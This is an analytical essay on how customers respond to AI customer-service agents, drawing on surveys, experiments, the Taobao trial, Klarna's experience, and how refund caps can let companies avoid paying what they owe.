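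Having a person confirm each deal takes a larger share of the profit on a small sale than on a large one. If the check takes five minutes of an employee's time and costs the company $3, a car dealer will gladly pay that to avoid a $7,000 mistake. For a shop that sells a $50 lamp for $45, the same $3 is a noticeable part of its $25 margin, and honouring a wrong price on one lamp would cost it only a few dollars. Legal risk therefore gives car dealers a much better reason to keep people involved than it gives online shops that let a chatbot haggle over small purchases.

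## What customers accept from an agent

Companies might also hold an action back because customers wouldn't accept an agent doing it. Customers have firm views about AI in customer service, but the actions that worry them aren't the ones companies restrict most. Their survey answers don't reliably predict how they behave when an agent handles their problem.

### What customers want, according to surveys

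Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March. Of these, 87% said it was essential that companies using generative AI for customer service also let them reach a person. Half said their interactions were easier when companies used generative AI. Among customers who use generative AI, 58% said it had already completed a task for them.

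Survey respondents can easily ask for the option to switch to a person and may never use it, so the 87% figure doesn't mean that customers would refuse to deal with an agent. OpenAI says that most people who use Travelers' claims assistant finish filing with it, even though they can ask for a specialist. When Gartner asked people who were unwilling to engage with AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person. A company could therefore satisfy much of this demand by making staff easy to reach, without restricting what the agent may do.

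Avaya, which sells customer-service systems, asked 558 US adults in September 2026 which actions they would let AI take without asking them again. According to Avaya's *What Your Customers Really Think About AI Agency*, 41% would let it start a refund they were eligible for, and 33% would let it reschedule an appointment. Only 8% would let it buy something within a spending limit they had set.

These answers are about what customers will let an agent do, not the limits companies set. Companies often cap refunds, but customer distrust is a poor explanation for the caps, because customers are fairly comfortable letting AI start an eligible refund. They have little to lose, since the money comes to them and the company bears the risk. They are least comfortable with unsupervised purchases, where their own money is at risk, although companies will gladly process a purchase once the customer has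 confirmed it.

Customers can also be too trusting. In the same survey, 40% would let AI update their profile or contact details without asking again. But a thief who changes the email address on an account may then be able to reset its password, so a company has good reason to be stricter than many customers want.

Customers, like companies, care whether an agent's actions can be reversed. Avaya found that 37% would let AI act alone only if they could easily reverse the action. But the answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Only 6% chose taking pre-approved actions as the most advanced role they were comfortable giving AI, although 41% had accepted the refund example. People seem more willing to delegate a specific task than a general role, so a survey that asks only whether they trust AI agents could understate what they would accept.

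Neither company reports asking whether people would bargain with an agent. The evidence on bargaining is indirect and comes mostly from experiments on how people react to bad offers and refusals.

### When the answer is no

Bain & Company's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025) argues that customers won't accept a refusal from a bot. In its example, a bank customer disputes a fee. If an employee and then a supervisor refuse to reverse it, the customer may get angry but eventually moves on. If a bot refuses, most customers will insist on speaking to a person, because the refusal feels less legitimate.

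The example is imaginary, and the accompanying data compare simple tasks with complex ones, not bots with people. In NPS Prism, Bain's service for comparing customer satisfaction, US banking and telecoms customers gave simple digital tasks average scores of 40 to 50, while scores for complex ones were sometimes near or below zero. A complex task such as disputing a fee may leave customers unhappy whether a bot or a person handles it. Bain also describes the scale as running from 0 to 100, which can't be right if some scores are negative.

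Part of Bain's claim has better support. In *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes*, Huang, Suri and Sénécal (2025) ran three experiments in which people received an unfavourable decision. Those who got it from an AI were more likely than those who got it from a person to turn to a human decision-maker to change it. They expected a person to be easier to persuade. The effect weakened when the company told them that AI and human decision-makers reached similar outcomes.

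This suggests that customers escalate partly because they expect staff to overturn the agent's refusal. A company could test whether they are right by counting how often staff do so. If staff overturn 3 in 100 refusals, publishing that figure might save customers and staff some time. If they overturn 40 in 100, customers are right to appeal, and the agent is refusing requests it should grant.

Customers may also be wrong about whether an agent or a person is easier to persuade. In Ng and colleagues' simulated complaints, agents could concede too much to very aggressive customers. A customer who discovers this has more reason to keep arguing with the agent instead of asking for a person.

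An earlier set of experiments seems to point the other way. In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) found that people are more likely to buy and more satisfied when a worse-than-expected offer comes from an AI than when it comes from a person. Their explanation is that people don't think a machine is being selfish. In their example, an Uber passenger whose fare home is unexpectedly three times the fare into town should resent the price less if an algorithm set it.

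The two findings are compatible because Garvey and colleagues looked at how people respond to an offer, while Huang and colleagues looked at whether people try to change a decision. Someone might resent an AI less than an employee but still ask for an employee in the hope of getting more. Customers may therefore react more mildly to a price increase if an agent announces it, but a company whose agent refuses refunds should expect appeals.

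The effect reverses when an offer is better than expected. People respond more favourably to such an offer from a person, because they don't credit a machine with kindness either. Goodwill credits are meant to make customers feel better about the company, so if customers appreciate a $20 credit less when it comes from an agent, the company spends the same amount for less benefit. This is a reason to have employees grant concessions, as L'Oréal does with discount codes, even if an agent would choose the amounts equally well.

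The American Marketing Association concludes from a review of marketing research that a humanlike AI can create goodwill when the news is good but make customers suspicious when the news is bad or the exchange is adversarial. Haggling is usually adversarial, so a dealer that gives its bargaining agent a human name and a chatty manner may make customers warier.

Garvey told the University of Kentucky that the research began with whether people have a "blind spot" when negotiating with an AI that leads them to accept an offer they would reject from a person. He and his colleagues question whether companies should use AI to get around customers' resistance to poor offers. If the effect holds for today's agents, companies would have a commercial reason to let them bargain and an ethical reason to be careful.

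It isn't clear that this holds. The nearest test with language models is *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), which asked people to judge behaviour in two economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. People judged it as appropriate to reject a low offer from a language model as to reject one from a person. In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, they judged low offers from a language model less acceptable than the same offers from a person.

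People were therefore no more tolerant of poor offers from a language model, and were sometimes less tolerant. They also judged a high offer in the ultimatum game to be less acceptable from a language model, which fits Garvey and colleagues' finding about good news. This does not directly replicate that finding, because people were judging what is appropriate rather than deciding whether to buy something. The model was also acting for a person, so they may have blamed that person for a selfish offer. But a shop's agent acts for the shop, so customers can blame the shop in the same way.

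### What changes when customers know it is AI

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When customers know it's AI*, tested how people react to apologies and explanations written by a language model. They collected 18 complaints and the merchants' replies from food-delivery platforms in China and the UK. Some complaints were routine, such as a late delivery, and others were emotionally charged. Participants rated human and AI replies before and after learning which were written by AI.

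Participants considered the AI competent in routine cases. In emotional cases, they reacted negatively to its humanlike language, especially once they knew a machine had written it. They saw the sympathy as fake. People more familiar with generative AI were more critical, so customers won't necessarily become more accepting as they get used to it.

These results are a better argument against late disclosure than against disclosure itself. The participants learned that a sympathetic message came from an AI only after reading it, as a customer might learn halfway through a complaint that "Quinn" is software. A notice at the start, which some laws now require, lets the customer adjust their expectations before the agent apologises. The agent can also spend less of its message apologising and more of it explaining when the refund will arrive. However, the participants were rating messages rather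 than trying to recover their own money, and a real customer may tolerate some fake sympathy if the refund is quick.

### What happened in live service

The strongest evidence about real customers comes from a randomised trial at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024, which *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses. Of 647 customer-service workers, 302 supervised an AI agent that handled standard issues, and the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the data were simple enough for the agent.

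In those simple chats, the agent cut the average duration by 16.8%, and customers were about as likely as before to come back within a week with the same problem. But the average rating fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The agent seems to have solved problems about as often as people did but pleased customers less. Both measures are imperfect, since customers rated only 17% of all chats, and someone who doesn't come back may have given up.

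Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's chats with similar ones that staff handled from start to finish.

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished it alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |
| Software passed it on because the agent couldn't solve the problem | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
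| A worker stepped in early | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
| Software passed it on because the customer was upset | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.928 |

The first row is the most surprising. Ratings were far lower, even though these chats went smoothly enough that nobody stepped in, were much shorter, and customers were no more likely to come back. If the second group's ratings didn't change, these chats account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall, so better handovers alone wouldn't have prevented most of it. Wang and colleagues think the agent's style of communication is the likely cause. Customers may also have rated it lower just because it was a machine.

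The last row probably exaggerates the harm, because the software picked out those chats when the customer was upset, while the matched chats with staff also included contented customers. Still, the transcripts show a real problem with these handovers, as workers who took over from the agent at this point replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. By then the customer had often been frustrated for some time, and the workers may have thought the conversation was beyond saving.

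A company that promises access to a person therefore has to provide it early. In Avaya's survey, 64% of respondents wanted an automatic transfer after several failed attempts, but at Taobao a transfer at that point could have come too late for the employee to repair the damage.

Workers who supervised the agent in the trial had more attention for their other chats, where ratings rose by 0.091 points. There were so many more of these other chats that the overall average rating didn't change significantly, which hid how much customers disliked the agent. Newer models may please customers more than the 2024 system did, but their technical test scores aren't enough to tell whether they do.

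People may also find it easier to resist an AI that wants something from them. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers who asked borrowers to make overdue payments. The AI callers were substantially less effective. Having people take over after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. They were also more likely to miss later payments.

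The researchers followed borrowers for a year, so the calls took place in early 2024 at the latest, and today's voice agents might do better. Collecting a debt also differs from selling a car. But the result is a warning for a company that expects an agent to hold firm in a negotiation, because customers may take its final offer less seriously than an employee's.

The payments company Klarna is the best-known example of bringing people back. It froze customer service hiring in 2023 and by 2024 had effectively replaced 700 people with a chatbot, according to Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges*. Service quality fell and customers were dissatisfied. In May 2025, Klarna said it was hiring people again. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on the chatbot to cut costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced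 Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*.

Klarna kept its agent, however. That November, Siemiatkowski claimed that the agent did the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Klarna now uses AI for routine inquiries and people for harder ones. In November 2026, it also announced a personal assistant that handles shopping, returns and bookings for customers. In *From returns to restaurant bookings*, Klarna promises to keep customers "firmly in control", for example by having them approve email replies. Klarna's experience suggests that customers object more to losing access to people than to automation, although the staffing and savings figures don't measure customers' opinions.

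It is also unclear how common such reversals are. IBTimes UK cites a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half in which 32% of 2,000 US hiring managers said their organisation had cut a job because of AI and later rehired for the same role. The survey covered all kinds of jobs, and the most common reasons for rehiring were lost knowledge, the need for oversight and disappointing productivity, not customers' objections.

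### When a limit saves the company money

A company may claim that it doesn't let its agent give refunds because it wants to protect customers' trust, when the real reason is that it saves money by refunding fewer customers.

This is possible without any AI. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* argues that limiting what first-level staff can pay helps companies control payouts, because customers who want more must spend extra time and effort going to a manager, and those with less serious complaints don't bother. A customer-facing agent with a low payment cap can easily replace the first-level employee.

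Suppose a company owes each of 1,000 customers $80, but its agent can pay only $50. To get the other $30, a customer has to phone during office hours and explain everything again. If 600 of them decide that $30 isn't worth the trouble, the company keeps $18,000 that it owes. If the agent instead sends the full $80 request to an employee with the records attached, the customers don't have to do anything, and the company pays everyone. Both designs have the same $50 cap, so customers can't infer the company's motive from the cap alone.

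According to the University of Minnesota's summary of the same research, hassle can also reduce illegitimate claims as well as costs. A company can therefore truthfully say that its limit prevents fraud, even though the limit also saves it money on valid claims. Customers lose most when they find it hardest to complain, for example because they can't make calls at work or don't speak the company's language well.

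How easily customers can reach a person is a good first test of whether a company limits its agent because customers want people to make the decisions. A company that restricts the agent and hides the phone number isn't responding to customers' distrust of AI. *Artificial Incompetence* (2026), from the UK complaints service Resolver, describes customers caught in endless loops or unable to get meaningful human help. Resolver asked the public for stories about AI customer service, so these accounts show that such problems happen but not how often.

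Other evidence would help to separate the two motives.

| What to check | Fits preventing errors | Fits avoiding payment |
|---|---|---|
| Requests above the cap | The agent passes them on with the records | The customer has to start again elsewhere |
| Refusals | The agent refuses only when a fixed rule settles the matter | The agent can refuse freely but pay very little |
| Customers who give up | The company checks whether it owed them money | Nobody counts them |
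| A fall in the agent's error rate | The company raises the cap | The cap stays where it was |

An experiment would be more convincing. The company could raise the refund cap from $50 to $100 for a random half of its customers and have graders check the additional refunds. If payouts rose by $10,000 and $8,000 of that went to customers who were entitled to it, the old cap was mostly withholding money the company owed. That wouldn't prove anyone intended this, but the company would then have a hard time justifying the old cap as protection if it kept it.

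This criticism applies much less to bargaining. A shop that won't haggle isn't withholding anything it owes customers, and its fixed price may be fairer to those who dislike arguing. But the shop could still save money by having an agent refuse all discounts while employees quietly give them to anyone who insists on speaking to a person.

Customers' own AI tools may make hassle less profitable. Capacity surveyed 1,000 US consumers, and 58% said they would be more likely to contest a refusal if they were using AI, ConsumerAffairs reports. Capacity sells customer-service automation software, and people don't always do what they predict. But if an assistant can write the complaint and wait on hold, the $30 in the earlier example becomes worth pursuing for many of the 600 customers who gave up.
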